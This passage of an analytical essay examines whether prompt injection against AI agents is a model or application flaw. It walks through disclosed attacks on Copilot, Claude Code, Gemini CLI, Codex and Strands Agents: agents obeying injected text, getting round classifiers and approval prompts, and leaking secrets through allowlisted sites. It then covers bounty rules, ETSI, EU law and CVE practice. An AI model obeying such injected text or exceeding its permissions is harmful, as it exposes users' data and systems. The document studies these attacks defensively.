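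Anthropic has gone another way with Claude Code, whose auto mode uses a classifier to take over many of the user's approvals. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. This may well be an improvement, since people were approving nearly everything and a classifier doesn't get tired. But it makes the product's safety depend on a model again, and attackers can study a classifier just as they study the agent, as Rehberger did.

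### How much a builder can fix alone

A builder who can't change the model can still limit which actions are possible, and ordinary code will enforce those limits whatever the model outputs. For an assistant that only summarises mail, leaving out the sending tool, web access and external images solves most of the problem, without the need for CaMeL. If the builder includes them for convenience and a stranger uses them to steal the user's mail, she bears much of the blame.

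An assistant that answers email is harder to secure through application design, because its job is to act on what other people write. Its builder can limit what information each reply can use and where it can be sent, but the assistant still has to judge whether a request is genuine. For that, the builder depends on the model developer to improve the model's judgement and on the user for approval. Making the design stricter would mostly make the product less useful.

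The benchmark results also leave out setting and maintaining policies, which CaMeL's designers expected to be the hardest work for users. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, partly because any particular set would have been arbitrary. Someone who connects it to a real mailbox must decide who may receive which information, revise the rules when she changes jobs or gains a client, and answer the questions that the rules generate. A policy that is too loose lets the stranger's address through, and one that is too strict brings back the constant requests for approval.

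## In reported cases, what was actually changed?

When researchers report injection attacks on products that people already use, what the vendor chooses to change is some evidence of where it thinks the flaw lies. In the cases below, vendors mostly changed the harness or its default permissions. Anthropic declined to change one product, and none of the fixes that vendors described changed a model. But in nearly every case, a model that ignored the attacker's text would also have prevented the harm, so the fixes don't show that the application view is right.

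### A leak that Microsoft fixed on its own servers

In Aim Labs' EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal files. The researchers told Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May (Information Security Buzz), so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection" (TechRepublic, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*), and its severity was 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited it (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

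It is unclear what Microsoft changed. Its one-sentence description covers only the effect of the attack, and GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product without a version number. Outsiders can't compare the old version of a hosted service with the new one. Microsoft may have changed the model, a filter, the way Copilot searches files, or its rules about links.

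*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack on Copilot that evaded Microsoft's existing classifier for injected text and got around a control that redacted links. The classifier was meant to recognise the attack and the redaction to limit its effects, so the case doesn't favour either approach.

Aim Labs called the problem an "LLM Scope Violation" and argued that an email from someone without privileges should not be able to connect to privileged data. This is close to David C's privilege rule, which would have stopped Copilot from searching internal files while it was processing a stranger's message. A model that treated the message only as information would also have prevented the leak.

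### A calendar entry that could run programs

Claude Desktop Extensions connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other software. Some only read data, such as a calendar, while others can run commands on the user's computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security company LayerX, describes a user who asks Claude to check her latest calendar events and "take care of it". If one of the events contains an attacker's instructions, Claude may follow them and download and run the attacker's code. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions.

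LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic, which decided not to fix it "at this time". In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez did not dispute that the attack worked. But she said a victim must have installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts, so "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the existing protections on the user's computer. She added that prompt injection affects all language models and that the whole industry is working on it. On this account, permissions are the user's responsibility and prompt injection is everyone's problem, so Anthropic has nothing to fix in the extensions themselves.

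LayerX complains that the attack runs without the user's consent, and Martinez says that the user consented. Both can be right, because the user may have agreed to let each extension run, but nobody asked her whether text from a calendar could start a program. Her consent to each tool separately is little evidence of what she would accept when an agent passes data from one to the other.

The experts CSO Online interviewed disagreed about where the fault lay. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that agents exist to chain actions together and that this was "the architecture, not a bug". He wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries, but thought the real fix was for companies to control which extensions their staff use. Rock Lambros, the head of the security firm RockCyber, rejected the idea that agents simply work this way, pointing out that Anthropic had already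 built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped these extensions without one. Lambros has the stronger argument, because an agent could chain harmless actions freely and still have to ask before running a program.

LayerX's Roy Paz said that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet do ask for permission before going beyond the user's instructions. If so, other vendors had found this practical. However, CSO Online gives no details of his tests, and such products also differ in what they can access. Paz expected a fix to take Anthropic weeks and require a full redesign.

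The user's request in this example leaves nearly every detail to the calendar's content, like the open requests that Ma and colleagues found hardest to protect. To resist the attack, the model would have had to infer that taking care of a calendar doesn't include running a stranger's code. LayerX calls the model's misjudgement "the critical failure", but a few paragraphs later it identifies the root cause as Claude's ability to transfer data from a low-risk extension to a high-risk one. It thus treats the same attack first as a model vulnerability and then as an application vulnerability.

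### Three patches to one boundary

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2026. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he ran the attacks on the vendors' own GitHub repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. In those repositories, the agents start automatically, for example when somebody files a bug report, and nobody approves each command. The harness has to separate safe commands from unsafe ones, while the workflow's keys may be within the agent's reach.

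Anthropic's product for such workflows is Claude Code Action. Arent, who published notes on Meged's talk about the attacks, describes three rounds.

1. Anthropic had approved a few commands in advance and built 23 checks to detect injected commands. One approved command could still start another program, and the checks didn't notice. An attacker who filed a bug report could therefore take the workflow's keys. Anthropic removed most of the agent's commands.
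2. Meged found that the agent could read files outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand, because it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier. It would be interested, though, in a way to get data out. Meged then used a reporting feature that published the agent's results, and Anthropic closed that channel.
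3. Claude Code also had a list of about 98 websites that the agent could fetch pages from without permission. The list included Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and data. Meged showed that the site's public statistics were enough to carry a secret out, so the agent never had to contact a server of the attacker's.

Anthropic published an advisory about the last of these on 13 June 2026, according to the security company Wiz. The flaw's public record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), classes it as a "permissive list of allowed inputs" and rates its severity as medium (6.0). It adds that an attacker would need a way to put untrusted content in front of the agent. The record treats the list of websites as the flaw and the model's obedience as a condition of the attack. Superhuman's list of approved image sites had the same kind of gap.

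Anthropic patched the product three times in about three months and paid a bounty each time. Meged says each patch closed the hole he had reported but also showed him where Anthropic now drew the line, and so where to look next. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that another team, GMO Flatt Security, disclosed a different flaw in Claude Code Action on 1 June. That flaw had a severity of 7.8 and could let an outsider steal secrets and push malicious code to a repository.

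Anthropic changed its harness three times, and each time the model's willingness to follow a stranger's bug report gave Meged another chance, which seems to support the model view. Meged himself calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and argues that the vulnerability lay in how the harness passed its decisions from one step to the next. It judged a command safe because the command only read files, and a later step published whatever the command had read. Neither decision was wrong by itself. He wants harnesses to check again when something uses the result, so that a secret doesn't become public merely because reading it was allowed.

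That remedy is entirely in the application, and it might have stopped both the second and third attacks. Nobody has shown that it would have, because Anthropic fixed the flaws one at a time. Meged is also a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems to find their flaws, and a person who tests the software around a model will mostly find flaws in that software.

### Google and OpenAI change what their agents trust

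Google responded to Meged by publishing an advisory in April 2026 on two flaws in Gemini CLI, its coding agent. The advisory is rated 10.0, the top of the scale. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces it as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded any configuration files it found there. If the folder held code submitted by a stranger, that code could include settings that made the computer run the stranger's commands.

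The second concerned permissions. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every tool call, which unattended workflows need. Operators could list the commands they allowed in this mode, and Google recommended a strict list for agents that read strangers' bug reports. But the harness ignored the details of the list, so an operator who thought he had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed all commands.

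Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has enforced the list and loaded a folder's settings only if someone has explicitly declared the folder trusted. Google warned that this would break some workflows and that others might fail without any message. It told users to review every affected workflow and, for those that handle strangers' contributions, to follow its hardening guidance before declaring the folder trusted. This risky choice is no longer made by default without notice to deployers, but they can still get it wrong.

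Google changed a general rule about what an unattended agent trusts, and accepted that this would break workflows. Meged says that Google called the change an "Update to the Trust Model", and he prefers this to a bounty for each bypass because the name presents the problem as structural. The advisory describes the change more modestly, as hardening folder trust and tool allowlists.

A more resistant model could have helped with only one of these flaws. An attacker who exploited the ignored list needed the model to follow their text. The settings file took effect through ordinary code, so that attack would have worked even with a perfect model. Google's later CVE entry, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (MITRE, 2026), describes only the settings file flaw. It places the flaw in the program that launches the sandbox, so the attacker's commands ran before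 the sandbox existed.

In OpenAI's case, a workflow sorted bug reports with two Codex agents in sequence. According to Arent, the first agent read the attacker's text and had no tools, while the second had a key that let it make changes on GitHub. But both worked in the same folder, where the first could leave a file that Codex loads as standing instructions. The second agent then treated the attacker's text as its own instructions. This resembles the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated between agents protected by CaMeL.

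OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the code, made the sandbox read-only and added the instruction file to the sandbox's protected files. It also documented the file as an untrusted input, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*. Underhill also reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be exposed. Each of those organisations has to reorganise its own workflow, because OpenAI's changes apply only to OpenAI's.

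The second agent acted as it was trained to, since developers are supposed to put instructions in that file. A better model could have stopped the attack only at the first stage, by refusing to write the file.

### The question that the model could switch off

AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), a bulletin published in August 2026, describes a flaw in a ready-made tool for Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents. The tool runs commands on the computer where the agent runs and asks a person to approve each one first. However, it had a setting that turned off the approval request, and the model could fill in that setting when it called the tool. A web page that the agent read could therefore cause it to run a command without anyone's approval.

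Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0 of the package. It told builders who could not yet upgrade to keep the tool away from agents that read untrusted content, and to run any agent that had the tool in an isolated environment with few privileges. OSV's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026) records Amazon's name for the flaw as "a prompt injection vulnerability in the shell tool". The words "prompt injection" suggest a model vulnerability, while "in the shell tool" suggests an application vulnerability. Amazon made the repair in the tool because the package holds tools that builders connect to a model of their choice.

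Of these cases, this one most clearly supports the application view. An approval requirement is useless if the program that must ask for approval can turn that requirement off, however often models obey strangers. The setting would have been a mistake even without an attacker, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents sometimes exceed their permissions when nobody is trying to deceive them.

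Three weeks later Amazon announced a similar flaw in the same package's code-running tool. In AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), the attacker bypassed the request for approval by having the model call the tool through another tool that makes several calls at once. From version 0.8.5, the code-running tool takes its approval setting only from the operator's environment, not from tool calls.

Amazon had meanwhile found similar flaws. The news site Forkast describes one in July that let injected text redirect a tool to an attacker's server and send the operator's key there. On 31 July, a bulletin from AWS (2026) described a tool that sent passwords only to approved sites but let the model choose the relay that carried them. On 6 August, a second bulletin from AWS (2026) described tools that store an agent's memories for many customers and let the model choose whose memories to open. That makes five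 flaws in about six weeks. In each, a protection depended on a value the model could supply, and Amazon repaired the tools one by one.

### Two questions for every case

One can test the views against these cases by asking whether a more resistant model would have stopped the attack with everything else the same, and whether a narrower permission would have stopped it with the same model.

| Case | What the vendor changed | More resistant model? | Narrower permission? |
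|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Something on its servers, not described | Yes | Yes: no internal files while reading a stranger's email, or no outgoing links |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Nothing, when LayerX published | Probably, though the user's request was vague | Yes: approval before running a program |
| Claude Code Action, three rounds | Allowed commands, then published output, then approved websites | Yes, in every round | Yes, but a different permission each time |
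| Gemini CLI, settings file | Default trust in folders | No | Yes: no automatic trust |
| Gemini CLI, command list | Enforcement of the list | Yes | Yes, and operators had already set one |
| Codex workflow | Separate jobs, read-only sandbox, protected file | Yes, at the first agent | Yes: no shared folder |
| Strands Agents Tools | The tools, in version 0.8.0 and later | Yes | Yes: no power to cancel approval |

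Most rows have a yes in both columns, which means the attack needed both a compliant model and a broad permission. Each was what lawyers call a "but for" cause, because the harm would not have happened without it. That doesn't establish which of the two was the flaw.

Too many conditions pass this test for it to identify the flaw. Meged's attacks would also have failed if GitHub had not allowed strangers to file bug reports, and nobody blames GitHub for that. EchoLeak would have failed if companies didn't accept email from outside. Calling one condition the flaw requires a further reason, and the two camps have different reasons, though neither has to dispute anything in the table. Thacker picks the condition that somebody can remove today, while Miessler picks the one that keeps turning up in different products.

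Finding that a flaw did not depend on the model is more useful than finding that it did, because it rules out the model as the cause. The settings file in Gemini CLI would have run regardless of what the model did, so the model was not at fault. The same researcher reported it in the same project as flaws that did depend on the model, and labeling all of these cases "prompt injection" obscures that difference.

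The yeses also differ in degree. A more resistant model would usually have stopped each attack, while a permission that the harness enforces stops the call every time. But the permission stops only that call, and the answers in the last column rely on hindsight. Before Meged's third report, few people would have proposed removing a popular website from a list of safe ones. A more resistant model would have offered some protection in all three rounds, and would offer some against any attacks found later.

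### Cases without a patch

The vendors' fixes are weaker evidence for the application view than they appear, because a company publishes an advisory when it has a new version for people to install. Published cases therefore overrepresent flaws in products that a vendor can patch, and so flaws in harnesses.

Similar reports have led to far fewer public records. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed "Comment and Control", a class of attack in which text in a GitHub comment or bug report takes over a coding agent. It worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. According to securityv0 (2026), a small website, none of the flaws received a CVE identifier. The blog vibecodehq adds that none of the companies published an advisory, and that GitHub first dismissed the report it received, then reopened it and paid a bounty. Neither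 site is a strong source, but both say that no CVE identifiers were assigned.

Some reports lead to no change. In February 2026 the security firm Mindgard sent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a report about coding agents that keep trusting something after the user has approved it once. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5" and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". Microsoft likewise ruled Russell's Copilot findings out of scope. A sample of only advisories would leave out every case in which the vendor saw no flaw, and the two views differ most over what to do in those cases.

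The sample also has no row with "no" in the last column. Attacks on the agent that reads security logs and on the recruiter's system that scores CVs would each add one. Neither attack involves stealing a key or running a program, so a researcher has little to demonstrate. The company may also never learn that the attack happened.

Researchers found all the flaws in the table, and the attacks they describe are demonstrations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's notes on the Claude Code website flaw and the Gemini CLI settings flaw list no known exploitation. We can therefore learn from these cases what a skilled attacker could do against default settings, but not how often real attackers try these methods or which step usually stops them.

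Finally, a company can improve a model without announcing a fix for any particular attack. Companies publish advisories so that users will install a fixed version, such as 0.39.1 or 2.1.163, but they can change a hosted model without users installing anything. The models in these products may now resist such text better than when the researchers tested them. The lack of model repairs in this sample is therefore weak evidence that developers made none.

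## Who is expected to fix the flaw?

Many companies that sell agents run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The published rules show in advance which attacks a company accepts responsibility for fixing. Standards bodies and legislators have also begun to assign duties. Most of these rules put the burden on whoever sells or runs the product, as the application view would, but some flaws still have nobody responsible for them.

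### Google pays for actions, not answers

In October 2025 Google opened a bounty programme for its AI products. Its top category, "rogue actions", covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with "a clear security impact", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of these attacks in flagship products such as Search and the Gemini app, or up to $30,000 with bonuses for novelty and report quality. It pays up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data.

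An attacker can use indirect injection to do either. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The second is almost the same as the attack on the email assistant.

Google's AI bug bounty program excludes what Google calls content-related issues, such as a person getting Gemini to produce something offensive in his own session. This rules out jailbreaks and most direct injections, which affect only the person typing. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported more broadly that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are not in scope, so a reader would conclude that Google won't pay for the email theft. But the same article lists leaks of sensitive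 information and changes to a victim's account as in scope, without mentioning that injection is a common way to cause them.

Google had already made this distinction in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025. The rules accepted injections that a victim can't see and that change the victim's account, but not jailbreaks in a person's own session. They also accepted inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, if an attacker could exploit the error. This seems to cover the agent that reads security logs and ignores an intruder, so Google was willing to pay for reports of at least one kind of attack that no change in permissions would prevent.

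Google asks people to report content problems through a feedback button in the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records the context and model version, which Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google therefore uses both views, sending harmful actions to people who repair products and unwanted answers to people who train models.

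This is a sensible way to decide what to pay for, because a stolen mailbox is much worse than a silly summary, but it is less useful for identifying causes. As with Hardy's compiler, behaviour that is harmless today can become dangerous when the product gains a new power, and by then the original report may be one of thousands of complaints about bad answers.

### Bounties at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

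In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak the victim's data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

The threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who writes to thousands of people needs only some of their assistants to obey. Still, it is easier to meet than it looks, because a researcher can refine one email until it works reliably, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did. Model comparisons report much lower success rates because they average over many attacks, most of which fail.

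OpenAI also requires a reported flaw to be in the design or implementation of one of its active products, with clear steps to address it. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". Making a model less likely to follow strangers' text is a general improvement, so a researcher who reports only that the model follows such text too readily would presumably get nothing, while one who shows a particular agent leaking a particular user's files could be paid.

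Under Anthropic's current policy, published in May 2026, the programme covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with the model's content and responses, including jailbreaks. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, but according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic treats data theft through injection as reportable, after Rehberger tricked Claude into uploading a user's data to his own account. Anthropic also has a *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but it is for universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the question.

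Under its policy, Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with "one underlying issue". If that issue is that the model follows instructions from untrusted sources, as the model view holds, a single bounty would cover every injection anyone finds. But Anthropic paid Meged three times for attacks on Claude Code Action, so in practice it seems to count flaws in the harness.

Anthropic makes users responsible for some of the remaining risks. Claude Code has a mode that accepts the agent's file edits automatically, and other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this. Its documentation also makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them.

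Microsoft rates injection by its effect. In a 2024 copy of its severity scale, an injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user clicking anything. It drops to important if the user has to click something, and to a content issue if it only changes the output. Yet in the scale's example of an injection, the model wrongly ranks untrusted text above the system prompt. Microsoft's description of the cause therefore fits the model view, while its severity ratings fit the application view.

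The payments work the same way. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays at most $8,000 for "Inference Manipulation", $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest award, so a researcher has good reason to follow Thacker's advice and describe what the attack did.

| Company | Injection that can earn a bounty | Exclusions | Where excluded reports go |
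|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Changes a victim's account or leaks her data | Jailbreaks, alignment and other content issues | Feedback button, for training |
| OpenAI | Hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Jailbreaks; general improvements | Occasional private programmes for some jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Not named in the policy, but data theft is reportable | Model responses; effects of automatic edits | An email address for model problems |
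| Microsoft | Affects someone other than the attacker | Content issues; flaws in OpenAI's model; applications that users build | Microsoft's portal for content; OpenAI for its model |

Companies can also change or suspend these programmes at any time. On 1 October 2026 Google paused reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty until the end of the year because invalid automated reports had flooded the programme, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Its other bounties stayed open. A bounty rule is therefore evidence of what a company is willing to fix, but it doesn't oblige it to fix anything.

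### Developers and operators under ETSI's standard

David C aligned his advice on injection with ETSI TS 104 223, a voluntary specification that the European standards body ETSI published in 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It assigns most duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who embed or deploy one in their own infrastructure.

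These roles do not match the division between model and application. OpenAI is a developer when it trains a model, and so is a five-person company that writes an email assistant around that model. A law firm that installs the assistant for its staff is a system operator, and so is the small company if it runs the assistant on its own servers.

Both groups must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work, and must assess the risk of those permissions. This requirement matters most for the inbox. A builder would break it by putting a sending tool into an assistant that only summarises mail, and a law firm would break it by connecting the assistant to every partner's mailbox when it needed only one.

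ETSI also requires a developer who can't resolve a threat to tell the system operators, who must account for it in their own planning and tell the end users. A model developer who warns builders that its model sometimes follows instructions from strangers has met this duty, at least in part. Developers must also supply security updates where they can, so the warning doesn't excuse them from improving the model.

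David C's own recommendations leave some work to the operator. He wants the people who own the risk to understand that no product will eliminate it. He also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. For the email assistant, these could be a series of blocked attempts to send mail to the same unknown address. The model developer may see the text that passes through its model, but only whoever runs the harness can see which calls it refused.

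### What European law asks of the manufacturer

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, is a binding law that covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It places most duties on the manufacturer, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name. If the email assistant is an app that people install, the application builder is the manufacturer.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for weaknesses that come from a component somebody else made. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate other companies' components. If they find a vulnerability in one, they must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and they still have a duty to their customers to deal with it in their own product.

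These duties apply from 11 December 2027, as do requirements to sell products in a secure default configuration and to limit the impact of incidents. For the email assistant, a secure default would presumably require the user's approval before the assistant sends messages to strangers, unless she changes the setting.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security, but the final report is due a month after the fuller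 notification.

A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger these duties, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Based on what the vendors and researchers reported, none of the attacks on Copilot, Claude Code or Gemini CLI described earlier would have qualified. If somebody stole mail through the assistant, the builder probably couldn't postpone her final report until a better model arrived, because removing the sending tool would be a mitigating measure and she could do that at once.

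The Act is harder to apply when the model runs on another company's servers. It treats remote data processing as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or had it developed under her responsibility. The manufacturer's own server meets both conditions. A model she rents from OpenAI over an API probably doesn't, since OpenAI designed it for all its customers.

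She might instead count the model as a component, which the Act defines as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. This definition fits a model that she downloads and ships inside her app, but it less clearly fits a service that her app calls over the internet. If the service isn't a component, her duties to check components and report their flaws upstream may not cover the model, and the model developer may have no duties under the Act for the service it rents to her. She would still have to assess her product's risks, including what happens when the service returns wrong text.

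### The cheapest way to prevent a leak

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible. On this argument, the choice between repairing the model and repairing the harness depends on what each repair costs and how much harm it prevents, not on which one is "really" the flaw.

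Suppose 1,000 small companies each sell an email assistant to 10,000 people, and all the assistants use the same model. Each user receives ten attack emails a year, the model obeys 0.2% of them, and each resulting leak costs the victim $2,000. That makes 200,000 leaks and $400 million in harm a year.

The model developer could halve the model's rate for $20 million a year. Alternatively, each builder could let their assistant write only to people the user has written to before. Suppose this restriction costs each builder $50,000 a year and stops every leak, but makes the assistant less useful. The total cost to builders and users is $100 million a year if the typical user would pay $5 a year to avoid the restriction, and $550 million if they would pay $50.

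| Who acts | Cost of the precaution | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $400m | $400m |
| Model developer | $20m | $200m | $220m |
| All builders, and users barely mind | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| All builders, and users mind a lot | $550m | $0 | $550m |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the answer depends on how much users value the permission. When users would barely miss it, as with an assistant that only summarises mail, the builders are the cheapest avoiders, even though there are a thousand of them and only one model developer. When the permission is most of what users are paying for, as with an assistant that answers mail, the model developer is the cheapest avoider.

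The calculation probably overstates how well training works, because it assumes the 0.2% stays fixed. Attackers who study a model can succeed much more often than that, whereas a list of permitted recipients doesn't get weaker when the attacker rewrites his email.

The small builder has little reason to act unless someone makes her. Her users lose $400,000 a year, and to prevent that she would have to spend $50,000 of her own money and cause them some inconvenience. A large customer could require the restriction in its contract, but most users can't negotiate, and she can't negotiate much with the model developer either. The Cyber Resilience Act would require her to act regardless, which is better than waiting for her users to find out.

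Suppose an administrator at one of the builder's customers removes the restriction so that the assistant can answer new clients. At first sight the administrator is the cheapest avoider, because leaving the setting alone costs nothing and she knows better than the builder what is in her colleagues' mail. On the figures above, removing the restriction costs an expected $40 a year per mailbox, so it is a good decision if answering new clients automatically is worth more than that.

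But she can make that decision only if she knows the 0.2% success rate. If the model followed the instructions in 2% of attack emails, the expected loss would be $400. She can't learn either figure from a setting labelled "send without asking", or even learn that a stranger's email can trigger a send. In later work with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked which party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. The administrator is that party only if the model developer has published realistic success rates and the builder has passed them on. ETSI's duty to pass on unresolved threats would help, although a general warning without numbers wouldn't be enough.

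The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's rule about automatic edits. Anthropic can fairly hold a programmer responsible if he knew that other software might run the edited files and turned on automatic edits to save time. The rule is much harder to defend if he thought he was only agreeing to fewer pop-up windows.

### Reports that belong to nobody

A company that places the flaw in the model can postpone changing its application. Anthropic says in its bounty policy that it has a project to fix a whole group of flaws in the window where Claude Code asks permission to run commands, and that it will probably close new reports about them as duplicates. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for reports of the kinds of vulnerability it is investigating "broad mitigations" for. Working on the general problem is better than patching each case, but until the work is finished, researchers have less reason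 to look for holes that attackers can still use.

Smaller builders can wait even more easily. Successive models have resisted prompt injection better, so a builder who only upgrades will see her product's risk fall. But David C fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if builders don't design for the problem.

A company that considers it normal for a language model to follow instructions can decide that there is nothing to fix. Willison recorded that Google had marked a report about its programming agent, Antigravity, as intended behaviour. Google also listed data theft and code execution through prompt injections in Antigravity's browser agent as known issues. It was working on them but paid no rewards for reports about them.

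Some reports may have no obvious recipient. Microsoft tells researchers to send flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, whose safety bounty is for flaws in its own products that can be addressed in a clear way. Someone who finds that the model inside Copilot obeys strangers too readily, but hasn't yet used this to steal anything, doesn't clearly qualify with either company. Microsoft also generally excludes applications that users build, and during a hacking event in early 2026 it specifically excluded user-created agents with an insecure design. That leaves only the person who built the agent to fix it, and they may have no security training or bounty programme.

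A company may accept a report and pay for it without telling anyone else, as happened with Guan's attacks on coding agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that he received $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and an undisclosed sum from Google. People running older versions had to upgrade to complete the fix, but they had no way of knowing this.

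## How do vulnerability and incident registries count these attacks?

CVE, the main vulnerability registry, records flaws by product, so its totals mostly reflect the view that attacks through agent tools are application vulnerabilities. Incident databases list harmful events, although at least one has included a demonstration. Neither kind of registry counts models that follow strangers' instructions. Any total depends on what the registry counts and who files records, so it can rise while successful attacks become rarer.

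### Who decides that a flaw gets a number

Each CVE record comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign identifiers within a certain scope. Many CNAs are software vendors that cover their own products. Others are bug bounty companies, research firms or national response teams. All CNAs must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the current version of which took effect on 25 August.

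1. **Determination.** The CNA decides whether a vulnerability exists. There must be a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour with no security impact shouldn't qualify.
2. **Assignment.** The CNA decides how many separate vulnerabilities there are, and normally gives each one an identifier.
3. **Publication.** The CNA publishes a record that names at least one affected product, describes the flaw and its type or cause, and links to a public source.

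The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope fits best, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, tell another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure, so researchers have more leverage after publishing.

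A vendor's admission that its product has a vulnerability also carries more weight than its denial. Other CNAs should accept the admission, but there is no matching rule for a denial. In practice, a denial may still stand because nobody contests it. Guan's attacks on coding agents apparently received no identifiers even after they became public.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may not use the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier, and the rule lists AI as an example. A vendor therefore can't refuse just because the flaw involves a language model, but it can still say that the model's behaviour has no security impact or that the user chose the risky setting.

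### Defaults, filters and the inbox

Under the rules, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly if an attacker can exploit them directly. They should not do so when an authorised user has changed a setting and the effect is well documented or commonly understood. An email assistant should therefore get an identifier if it sends mail without asking by default, but probably not if its user turned off the approval requests knowing the effect.

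This gives some support to Anthropic's reply to LayerX, but only if users could have known that a stranger's calendar entry might start a program.

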